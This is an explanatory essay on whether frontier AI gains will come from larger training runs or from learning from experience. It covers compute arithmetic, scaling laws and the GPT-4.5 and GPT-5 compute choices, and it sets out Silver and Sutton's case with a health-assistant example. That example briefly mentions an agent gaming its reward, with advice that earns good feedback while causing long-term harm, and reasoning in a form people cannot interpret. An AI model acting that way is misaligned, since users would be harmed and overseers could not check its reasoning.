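# Whether frontier AI progress depends on larger training runs or on learning from experience

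## What is being compared

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Today's frontier models are mostly large language models, which are neural networks that take in text, and often images or sound, and produce text, computer code or commands to other software. They have improved quickly, and AI forecasters disagree about where the next gains will come from. Some expect the main source to remain larger training runs, which use more computation to train each new model. Some expect it to be experience, meaning that systems learn from the results of their own actions. Others expect gains to come from many systems working together.

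Learning from experience also requires large numbers of computer chips, so part of the disagreement is about how developers should use their computing power.

### How developers make and run a frontier model

A model of this kind is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which set the strength of the connections in the network. Training adjusts these numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into stages, of which pretraining has traditionally used the most computation. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from a huge amount of data, much of it from the internet. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.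 The resulting base model holds a great deal of information about the world and how people write, but it mostly continues whatever text it receives.

Post-training makes the model useful. Part of it is more imitation, on smaller and better sets of examples. The other part is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model acts, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned the reward. One complete attempt at a task is called a rollout. For example, the model might write a dozen solutions to a mathematics problem. A program checks the final answers, and training makes the model more likely to use the kind of reasoning that led to correct ones. Someone has to supply the problem and the check, but not a worked solution.

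*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the company's training pipeline in more detail than is usually made public. (DeepSeek says its largest model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, trails the best closed models by three to six months in reasoning.) After pretraining, DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each of several fields, including mathematics, coding and agent work (carrying out tasks with software tools). Each specialist learned first by imitation and then by RL. The reward can come from a rule or a set of tests when these can check the answer. For other tasks, the model graded attempts against written criteria, and RL trained it to grade as well as to answer. DeepSeek then merged the specialists by distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another. In the variant it used, the student model writes its own answers and is trained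 to match the specialists' predictions more closely, so this last step also uses the model's own attempts.

After a model is released, its parameters normally stay fixed. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on scientists who have left the big laboratories to try something else, describes the weights as "frozen in time". Running the finished model is called inference. If a user corrects the model, the correction affects the rest of that conversation, because the model rereads the conversation as it answers. The correction does not carry over to a new conversation unless surrounding software saved a note. Developers do issue updates, often by further fine-tuning, and a product can improve from month to month that way. These improvements require the developer to retrain the model, because it does not learn while it is being used.

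Inference used to take relatively little compute. It now takes more because developers train models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and longer chains tend to give better answers on hard problems. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has three reasoning settings, which DeepSeek produced by varying the length penalty and the room for reasoning during RL. So one effect of RL is that models can make use of extra inference compute.

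### Counting the computation

Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For pretraining a language model there is a handy approximation:

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, arrived at the factor of 6 by counting operations. To process one token, the network uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. This forward pass yields the prediction. A backward pass then works out how to change the parameters, and it costs about twice as much, 4N. The tutorial *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* shows why: at each layer the backward pass needs two calculations of the same size as the forward one, the first for how the error depends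 on the layer's parameters, the second for how it depends on the layer's inputs, which the layers before it need in their turn. That makes 6N per token, over D tokens.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro can serve as the worked example. It has 1.6 trillion parameters in all, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so that 49 billion parameters do the work for any one token. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for a research institute's database of models, counts only the active sub-networks in such cases. DeepSeek pretrained the model on 33 trillion tokens. Hence

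C ≈ 6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Using all 1.6 trillion parameters by mistake would make the answer about 33 times too large. xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly ten times the correct answer.

The number is rough, partly because the formula ignores the compute needed to relate each token to the ones before it. That omission made little difference for Kaplan and colleagues, who mostly trained on passages of 1,024 tokens, but DeepSeek's training ended on passages of a million tokens and needed special methods to limit this compute. Even the estimates that Epoch AI labels "confident" could be off by a factor of three in either direction. The formula also doesn't show how to divide a budget between a bigger model and more data, which is the subject of the Chinchilla scaling law. A scaling law is a fitted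 formula that predicts performance from model size, data or compute.

By the same arithmetic, inference takes about 2N FLOPs per token because it needs no backward pass. A model pretrained on D tokens has therefore used as much compute in service as in pretraining once it has processed 3D tokens, which would be 99 trillion for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. RL takes about 2N FLOPs to generate each token of a rollout and about 6N more if the model trains on that token, not counting any compute used for grading.

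In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *More open questions*, Dwarkesh Patel divides a frontier lab's compute into pretraining, generating rollouts for RL, and inference. He points out that rollouts and inference are similar workloads, since in both a model writes tokens in answer to a task. Of the two, the model learns only from rollouts and does useful work only during inference. Many people expect this separation to disappear in the long run.

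### Three questions in one

Arguments over "scaling" versus "experience" usually combine three questions: how much compute a developer uses, whether the data comes from people or from the system's own attempts, and whether learning stops at release. Answering one leaves the other two open, as the main methods show.

| | Compute spent | Source of the data | Does learning go on after release? |
|---|---|---|---|
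| Pretraining | Very large; about 6N per token | Mostly people | No |
| RL before release | Can be very large; about 2N per token to generate a rollout, 6N more to train on it | The model's own attempts, at tasks and with rewards that developers set up | No |
| Continual learning | Inference, plus whatever the method of updating costs | The system's own attempts during use | Yes, by definition |
| Multi-agent work | Inference, multiplied by the number of instances | No new training data required; instances read one another's output | Not by itself |

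In continual learning, a system keeps learning during use and retains what it learns in one task for later ones. A multi-agent system consists of several AI instances that divide, check or debate work on a shared task. Such systems grow out of "agent harnesses", which are already common. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) explains that harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex break a large project into pieces that a model can handle. Ten instances working on one piece each use about ten times as much inference compute as one instance working on one piece. The instances' parameters do not change unless a developer later trains on records of the work.

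The row for RL before release is hard to classify because it involves both compute and experience. In each rollout, the model acts, receives feedback and changes as a result, which is learning from experience, but rollouts also use compute. A laboratory that doubles its RL budget therefore increases both with the same spending, so "compute or experience" is not a strict either-or. Someone who says that experience will matter more than compute could mean that a FLOP spent on rollouts now adds more capability than a FLOP spent on human text, which developers can test. Or they could mean that systems have to keep learning after release, in which case even a very large amount of RL beforehand would not be enough. A person can reasonably believe either of these and reject the other.

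A system can learn entirely from its own experience and still need a great deal of data. The Transformer article contrasts a teenager in Florida, who needs 50 hours of supervised driving before getting a licence, with the driving system of the robotaxi company Waymo, which has covered more than 200 million miles on the road and billions more in simulation. Both learned by driving, but they differ in sample efficiency, which is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill.

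The table also simplifies practice slightly. DeepSeek filtered machine-generated pages out of its web data but added data about agent work in a later phase of pretraining to improve the model's coding, so "mostly people" is the strongest accurate description of where pretraining data comes from.

### "The Bitter Lesson"

Both camps appeal to *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. He attributes this mainly to the exponentially falling cost of computation. Researchers tend to work as if the amount of computation available to them were constant, and within a single project, building in expert knowledge is often the only way to do better. Over a slightly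 longer period, however, so much more computation becomes available that simpler methods overtake those built on expert knowledge.

Sutton's first case is chess. The program that defeated world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years encoding an understanding of the game. Go followed the same course 20 years later, except that programs also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems with built-in knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later improved on the statistical methods with even less built-in knowledge and even more computation. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Each time, Sutton writes, the built-in knowledge helped at first and pleased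 the researchers who added it, then progress levelled off, and the breakthrough came from methods that relied on more computation instead. He names search and learning as two families of method that seem to keep improving however much computation they get.

Sutton's essay appeals to believers in larger training runs because pretraining uses one generic objective and a generic network, and it has absorbed every increase in compute so far. A 2026 article on Econlib, an economics site, reads the essay as support for scaling, by which it means larger models with more data and compute. Its evidence includes GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which succeeded where earlier systems had relied on linguistic rules. Sutton's text gives this reading some support, since he credits the gains in speech recognition partly to learning on huge training sets, which consist largely of recorded human speech.

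The other camp cites the end of the essay, where Sutton asks for "agents that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". A library of human text is about as large a store of human discoveries as anyone could assemble. On this reading, pretraining is another way of building in human knowledge, and although it has been far more successful than the older ways, it should level off as they did. Sutton himself takes this side. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, which opened on whether large language models are a dead end, he objected that they mimic people and do not work out for themselves what to do.

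Econlib's reservation is that scaling still depends on human insight, for instance in RL from human feedback, where people rate a model's answers. This applies more to the slogan than to the essay, because Sutton warns people against designing the discoveries themselves but wants them to keep designing the methods of discovery.

The essay does little to settle the dispute between the two camps. It supports whichever method keeps improving as computation grows, but gives no way to identify that method in advance. The argument favours experience if useful human text runs short, and pretraining if extra RL brings little improvement. AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go through self-play with no human openings or strategy, can be cited for either side. Econlib lists it as evidence for scale, but it is equally good evidence for experience, since all its data came from its own games,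 which took a great deal of computation to play.

Supporters of larger training runs think that putting more compute into each new model, with pretraining as the foundation, will remain the main source of progress. Supporters of learning from experience, including Sutton and David Silver in a joint paper on an "era of experience", think that human data is running out as a source of new ability and that the next large gains will come from systems that learn from their own actions, eventually after release as well as before it. Supporters of collaboration think that many AI instances, by dividing work and checking one another, can do what no single model could do alone.

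## The case for larger training runs

For most of the past decade, AI models trained with more computation have performed better, and researchers could often predict roughly how much better. People who favour larger training runs expect this to continue. They add that critics have said several times that the trend was ending, and have so far been wrong.

### The position in 2026

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, set out his version of the argument in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. It goes back to "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", a document he wrote in 2017, which argues that progress depends heavily on a few basic ingredients and very little on clever new methods. He recalled seven ingredients: raw compute, the quantity of data, the quality and breadth of data, the length of training, an objective that can keep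 making use of more of the other ingredients, and two related to numerical stability, which keeps a huge training run from breaking down.

Predicting text is one such objective, and pursuing a goal for a reward is another, so Amodei counts RL as a further case of his hypothesis. He says that RL improves with compute just as pretraining did, a claim tested in a later section. He also said that pretraining was "continuing to give us gains". His idea of scaling therefore covers more than larger pretraining runs and includes much of what the other camp calls experience.

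Amodei bases his argument for broad training on OpenAI's early language models. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow body of fiction, and getting better at that fiction did not make it much better at other text. GPT-2 was trained on a broad sample of the internet and began to handle tasks it had never seen. Amodei expects the same to happen with RL as training expands from mathematics contests to code and then to many other kinds of work. Patel doubted this and asked why companies pay for special training environments to teach models to use Slack if a model that learns on the fly is close. Amodei answered that companies want variety in the training and are not trying to cover every skill.

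OpenAI's leaders make a similar bet. Its president, Greg Brockman, told Alex Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the debate over how far text models can go is settled, and that they will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work. He described a coming model, code-named Spud, as a new pretrained base that drew on about two years of research and that OpenAI would then develop further with RL. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested in a blog post reported in The Decoder's *Sam Altman says scaling up compute is the "literal key"* that ten gigawatts of computing might be enough either to find a cure for cancer or to tutor every student on earth, and that the world should build enough to do both. According to The American Bazaar, OpenAI's computing capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts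 in 2025.

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, gives a more qualified account in *Building abundant intelligence* (2026). She writes that the goal is "not simply more compute, bigger models, or lower token prices". In one of her examples, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, a public set of puzzle games, rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent without new training, through better handling of the model's earlier reasoning and context.

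All of these people run companies that raise money to buy chips, so their confidence is weak evidence. The measurements are more useful.

### The scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and measured how well each predicted text it had not seen. For each token in that text, they took the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model had given it. A probability of 100 percent scores 0, and a probability of 37 percent scores about 1. The average score over many tokens is called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions.

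They found that, with a sensible choice of model size, the loss L follows a power law in compute:

L = (C₀/C)^0.05

where C₀ is a constant. The relation held across eight orders of magnitude, meaning a range in which the largest budget was 100 million times the smallest. Each doubling of compute lowers the loss by about 3.4 percent, and each tenfold increase by about 11 percent. The shape of the network hardly mattered. One comparison varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 and changed the loss by only a few percent. This is the kind of result that Amodei's hypothesis would lead one to expect, since design choices made little difference and quantity made a lot. Kaplan and colleagues also noted that the curve must flatten eventually, because the loss cannot fall to zero.

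"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much data. Developers largely followed this advice, training GPT-3 and several larger successors on roughly 300 billion tokens each.

Kaplan and colleagues gave poor advice on how to divide compute between model size and data. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the compute means about 3.2 times as many of each. They attribute part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters and which developers lower gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run. This distorted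 their comparison between size and data, because a model measured partway through a long schedule performs worse than one whose schedule ended at that point.

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their results with a formula that treats the two separately:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. As before, N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor, because nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. A/N^α is the penalty for having a model of limited size, and B/D^β is the penalty for training it on a limited amount of data.

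DeepMind tested the recommendation with a model called Chinchilla, which gave the formula its usual name. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had used about the same compute, but with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on almost every test.

### What ten times the compute buys

With Chinchilla's published constants, ten times the compute would lower the model's loss by less than 4 percent. Chinchilla used about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND rule. Its size penalty is 406.4/(70 × 10⁹)^0.34 ≈ 0.083 and its data penalty is 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 0.163, for a total loss of 1.937. If parameters and tokens grew by the same factor, ten times the compute would be enough to train 221 billion parameters on 4.4 trillion tokens. The penalties would shrink to 0.056 and 0.118, and the loss would fall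 to 1.865.

The published constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a figure, then fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values, which the DeepMind researchers confirmed. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 added to the error, overstating the data penalty by about 13 percent for a typical dataset.

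| | Published constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Size penalty, 70 billion parameters | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Data penalty, 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Loss | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| Loss at ten times the compute | 1.865 | 1.921 |
| Fall in loss | 0.072 (3.7%) | 0.053 (2.7%) |

(Some columns do not add exactly, because of rounding.)

The correction also removes an inconsistency between the published constants and Chinchilla's design. A developer has divided a training budget well when one percent more parameters and one percent more tokens would lower the loss equally, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. For Chinchilla, the published constants give 0.028 on the left and 0.046 on the right, which would mean the model should have been smaller and trained on more data. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that those constants imply about 70 tokens per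 parameter, but DeepMind used 20, which its other two methods supported. With the corrected constants, both sides are about 0.028.

A well-known rule of thumb is to train on twenty tokens per parameter, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now often train small models on far more data than that, because small models are cheaper to run.

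The formula works less well as a forecast. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to only the lower-compute DeepMind runs, then used it to predict runs with up to 50 times more compute. The predictions were poor and worsened as the gap in compute grew, even though the formula describes the full dataset well. The constants also depend on the training text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to models trained on a different collection of web pages, and its result implies a loss floor of about 1.87. So the claim that one known equation governs future models is false, but there is better support for the weaker claim that a developer can predict the loss of its next large model by carefully measuring its own small ones. Patel (2023), in *Will scaling work?*, cites OpenAI's report that it forecast GPT-4's performance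 from models that used as little as one ten-thousandth of the compute.

### From lower loss to new abilities

A fall of 3 or 4 percent for ten times the money can matter more than its size suggests, for several reasons.

Most of the loss is irreducible, meaning that no model can remove it. Using ten times the compute reduces the rest by about 29 percent with the published constants, or 34 percent with the corrected ones.

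The loss is also an average over every token, and most tokens are easy. Even a weak model can complete a common phrase or close a bracket, so the improvement may come mostly from a few difficult tokens, such as the number after an equals sign or the name of the murderer at the end of a detective story. These tokens contribute little to the average, but they are often what a user wants.

A small improvement in accuracy on each step can greatly raise a model's success rate on long tasks. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 98 percent of the time will finish 36 percent of such tasks. At 99 percent per step, it will finish 61 percent.

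A small drop in loss can accompany a large gain in test scores, as it did between Gopher and Chinchilla. The formula with its published constants puts Gopher's loss at 1.993 and Chinchilla's at 1.937, a difference of under 3 percent (close to 1 percent with the corrected constants). Yet Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0 percent for Gopher. Professional-quality forecasters had expected the best model to reach only 63.4 percent by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla's result. Hoffmann and colleagues also made slight changes to the training algorithm and data mixture, so the lower predicted loss may not explain the whole gain.

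The gain was very uneven. Chinchilla's score rose from 49.4 to 67.2 percent in conceptual physics but fell from 37 to 32 percent in college mathematics, and it also fell in formal logic, econometrics and a test of moral scenarios. Some of this unevenness may be chance. Still, no one could have predicted it from the formula, because an average loss doesn't show which tokens became easier to predict. Two models with the same loss can be good at different things. This is a serious gap in the case for larger runs, because the law gives good reason to expect a bigger model to predict text better, but less reason to expect it to be able to do a particular job.

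Patel's essay, a debate between two invented characters, Believer and Skeptic, is mainly about this gap. Believer argues that good prediction requires understanding, because a model has to follow the theory of evolution to predict the next paragraph of a book about it. Skeptic replies that benchmarks such as MMLU mostly reward memory, citing a question about who was president when Bill Clinton was born. Skeptic prefers tests of practical work, and points out that GPT-4 could solve only 1.7 percent of the real programming problems in the SWE-bench benchmark at the time.

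Skeptic's position has held up worst on programming. In the 2026 interview, Amodei said models were writing 90 percent of the lines of code at Anthropic, though he called this "a very weak criterion", because engineers do much besides write code. Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working. But Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks scaling language models will never produce human-level AI, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, says the age of scaling has given way to another age of research, "just with big computers".

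Earlier predictions that AI progress would hit a wall have failed. This is evidence against a wall, but weaker evidence that larger training runs caused the progress, because algorithms and data improved over the same years. We try to separate the effects of all three in a later section.

### How fast training runs have grown

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the largest training runs grow about fivefold a year. OpenAI used to increase training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT.

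Training compute has grown much more slowly for the best models than for the largest ones. If compute grew fivefold a year, it would rise about 56-fold in two and a half years. But in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release in March 2023, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, according to Epoch AI. Some much larger models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly beat the best models from competing laboratories. This is evidence against the view that the size of the training run decides which model is best.

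The estimate of more than 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok-3 is among the largest published. Epoch AI estimates that training its successor, Grok 4, cost around $500 million. Developers of closed models generally do not publish the parameter and token counts required for the 6ND rule, so outsiders cannot apply it to the closed frontier models of 2026. This makes it hard to know whether those models have returned to the older trend.

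Published compute figures for a model usually cover only its final training run. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. A company can therefore use much more compute without making its final training runs larger.

### Whether the text will run out

If training tokens should grow in proportion to parameters, the data needed grows with the square root of compute. If compute grows fivefold each year, a developer would need about 2.2 times as many tokens each year, an increase far faster than people write new text. Starting from the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used, the developer would need about 370 trillion after three years. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion.

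In December 2023, Patel's Skeptic warned that high-quality text would run out the following year. He estimated that an AI able to write a scientific paper would take 10³⁵ FLOP to train and need 100,000 times more data than seemed to exist. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of that size would use roughly 6 × 10¹⁷ tokens, so Skeptic must have been assuming that around 6 trillion were available. DeepSeek has since trained one model on more than five times that many. The supply of usable training data was clearly larger than Skeptic thought, though DeepSeek's total may include repeated or machine-generated text and so doesn't measure how much people have written.

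Developers can stretch the supply of data by reusing text, adding images and sound, and choosing better material. DeepMind's scaling experiments made less than one full pass through most of their text, so the formula does not measure the benefit of repetition. Skeptic accepts all of these methods but replies that each gives a one-time gain, while the need for data keeps multiplying.

The more important reply is that models can generate their own data. Believer suggests that once a model solves a hard problem one time in a hundred, RL could reward the successful attempt. The success rate would climb to ten in a hundred, then ninety, and the model would move on to harder problems. When Patel wrote, Skeptic could fairly object that nobody had shown that RL adds to a model's underlying abilities. That objection is much weaker now. According to Epoch AI, new RL techniques from around September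 2024 let developers reach the same performance on some benchmarks with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute.

People who answer the data shortage with rollouts still believe in large training runs, but they have accepted the other camp's view that new data will come from models' own experience. Patel thought the whole approach would fail if self-generated data did not work.

Amodei also concedes that pretraining is puzzling because a model reads trillions of words, far more than any person does. He guesses that this doesn't matter much, because human brains start with a great deal of structure from evolution, while a model starts from random numbers. He therefore places pretraining somewhere between evolution and a person's own learning. If he is right, this inefficient use of data happens only once for each base model. The analogy is plausible, but it is still a guess, and it doesn't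 provide an estimate of how much data the next model will need.

### GPT-4.5 and the price of a bigger model

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes an OpenAI engineer who said the team had been aiming for "another 10x jump" and had to spread the training across several computer clusters because no single one was big enough. The result disappointed many people. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and regarded this as a disaster.

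The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, argues that GPT-4.5 performed about as well as its pretraining compute would predict. Meta released eight Llama 3 models of different sizes within eight months in 2024. Because they came out close together, differences between them should mostly reflect compute rather than better methods. Extending their trend to a model with ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute predicts benchmark scores at or slightly below GPT-4.5's actual scores.

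This is a good answer to the claim that scaling stopped working, but it probably makes GPT-4.5 look better than it is. GPT-4.5 came out nearly two years after GPT-4, and OpenAI's methods presumably improved in that time. With ten times the compute and better methods, it should perform well above a trend that accounts only for compute.

It also doesn't address the commercial problem. GPT-4.5 cost 15 times as much as OpenAI's GPT-4o per token of input and 10 times as much per token of output. Even if the scaling law holds exactly, a larger model can still be a bad purchase if a competitor gets the same improvement more cheaply another way.

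### Why GPT-5 was probably smaller

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first GPT model to use less than its immediate predecessor. The exact amounts are unknown, but Epoch AI considers it very likely that GPT-5 used less.

Epoch AI's explanation is that an extra dollar improved models most when spent on post-training. Until 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. With the new RL techniques, tripling the post-training budget helped at least as much as tripling the pretraining budget. In Epoch AI's illustrative example, a developer that would once have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training.

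OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as big as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time. Post-training needs many experiments and a lot of specially prepared data, both of which take longer with a larger model, and OpenAI was under pressure to catch up with Anthropic in coding. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once the experiments are included.

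Supporters of larger runs argue that this kind of saving cannot last. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, a $2 million post-training budget would grow to $20 million in four months and $200 million in eight. Post-training would then make up most of a run's cost, so tripling it would nearly triple the total. For this reason, Epoch AI expected growth in training compute to resume and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5, though it allowed that shortages of good text or RL tasks might prevent this. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but the prediction is hard to check because the company does not usually disclose training compute.

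## The case for learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, published in April 2025, Silver and Sutton explained why they expect AI systems' own experience to overtake human data as the main source of new abilities. Silver led DeepMind's research on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion at Go. Both men have since founded companies to pursue the idea, but the companies differ on how to do it, including how much computation it needs.

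### Why imitation should level off

Silver and Sutton accept that human data has made language models remarkably general, but they argue that imitation alone probably cannot take a system beyond human ability in many important subjects. They write that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have already used, or soon will use, most of the data good enough to improve a strong model. They also call the slowdown in progress from human data "demonstrable", but give no measurement of it.

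Even unlimited text would not contain a theorem nobody has thought of or a drug nobody has found. A model trained on text could still propose something new, because new theorems follow from old ones and a model that has read widely in two fields may notice a connection that specialists in each have missed. But imitation gives it no way to find out whether the connection is real. Sutton has similarly argued that generative AI cannot evaluate its own outputs and so cannot make real discoveries, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. That is a fair description of a base model but a poor one of a model that runs its own code, reads the error message and tries again.

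Silver and Sutton think machine-written training data does not help much if a fixed procedure produces it. If a developer uses one model to write mathematics problems for the next, the new model can learn nothing more from them once it can solve them all. An agent's own attempts stay useful for longer, because a stronger agent attempts harder things and fails in new ways.

Proponents also appeal to history. An agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by running experiments. But the people who ran them had usually studied the old ideas first, so this history is better evidence for adding experience to human knowledge than for doing without that knowledge.

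### A health assistant, step by step

Silver and Sutton expect future agents to differ from today's chatbots in four ways. One of their examples, a health assistant connected to a user's wearable devices, illustrates all four.

An assistant that learns from a continuing stream of experience would follow a user's sleep, activity and eating for months and adjust its advice as it went. A chatbot, by contrast, answers a question about insomnia and usually starts afresh the next day. Following the user for months would mean the assistant could recommend something that makes the first week worse, such as giving up afternoon naps, to improve sleep later.

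An agent does not have to wait months to learn from such a plan. Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton introduced in 1988, lets it learn from changes in its own forecasts. The agent keeps an estimate V(s) of the total future reward it expects from its present situation s. A day later it has received a reward r and is in a new situation s′, and it calculates an error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. If the agent expected 50 points in total, earned 1 today and now expects 52, then with γ = 0.99 the error is 1 + 51.48 − 50 = 2.48. Things are going better than it thought, so it raises its estimate for situations like yesterday's. The catch is that an untrained agent's forecasts are poor, so at first it is correcting one bad guess with another.

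The assistant would also have grounded actions and observations, meaning it would interact with the world directly as well as through conversation. For example, it would read the user's heart rate from a sensor instead of relying on the user's description. Silver and Sutton's other examples include agents that run code, operate a telescope or control a robotic arm in a laboratory.

An agent that learns from experience would also have grounded rewards, meaning rewards based on the effects of its actions. A health assistant's reward, for example, might combine resting heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. In RL from human feedback, people instead rate an answer before anyone has acted on it, which Silver and Sutton call prejudgement. They argue that an agent trained this way cannot discover strategies that its raters underestimate. People can also give grounded feedback, such as reporting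 how a cake tasted after eating it rather than judging the recipe in advance.

Somebody still has to decide how to combine these numbers. Silver and Sutton suggest using a neural network, R_θ, whose settings θ determine how much each signal counts for a given user's goal. Learning then happens at two levels:

- inner level: find the behaviour that earns the most reward under R_θ;
- outer level: adjust θ so that the user is more satisfied with that behaviour.

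Suppose θ gives too much weight to hours of sleep, so the assistant tells the user to spend ten hours in bed. The user complains of feeling sluggish, and the outer level reduces the weight. Silver and Sutton compare this to people revising a target once they see others gaming it, and they admit that this correction does not guarantee perfect alignment with the user's wishes. The scheme works when users notice the harm, but a diet that improves sleep next month and damages the kidneys in fifteen years would earn good feedback for most of that time.

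Finally, the assistant would plan from experience, using a world model, which predicts the effects of the assistant's actions. Before recommending a local gym or a health podcast, it would predict how each would change the user's heart rate and sleep. It would then recommend one, observe what happened and correct the world model. Silver and Sutton add that an agent could learn to reason in a more efficient medium than human language, though they acknowledge that this could make the agent harder for people to interpret.

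### AlphaZero and AlphaProof

DeepMind gave AlphaZero the rules of chess, shogi and Go but no human games. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. AlphaZero uses both to guide a search through possible continuations, then plays a move that the search rates highly. Training shifts the network's move probabilities towards the search's choices and its estimate towards the actual result of the game. Because the search chooses better moves than the network would alone, training on those choices improves the network, and the improved network then guides better searches.

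AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program, learned Go the same way. Huang and Lin report in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that dropping the human games and learning purely by self-play raised the system's Elo rating from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. They write for Sequoia Capital, which has invested in Silver's company. With a gap of 1,300 points, the weaker program would be expected to win about one game in 1,800. DeepMind had also redesigned the network and the search, so dropping the human games doesn't explain the whole gap. The result is still good evidence that a Go program can become superhuman without human games.

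Silver and Sutton emphasise that AlphaZero improved with a larger network, more self-play and more search time per move. All three require more computation.

AlphaProof writes mathematical proofs in a formal language, so software can check every step. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, then generated about 100 million more by interacting with the proving system. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, and did better than the language models that Silver and Sutton compared it with. That comparison is now out of date, because language models have become much better at mathematics since early 2025, partly through RL on problems with checkable answers. Their improvement supports the claim that experience matters, but weakens the claim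 that language models are the wrong place to start.

In both Go and formal proof, an attempt uses only computation, a failure harms nobody, the program can try again immediately, and the score is exact. The program also practices on the real task, since a game that AlphaZero plays against itself is a real game and a proof that passes the checker is a real proof.

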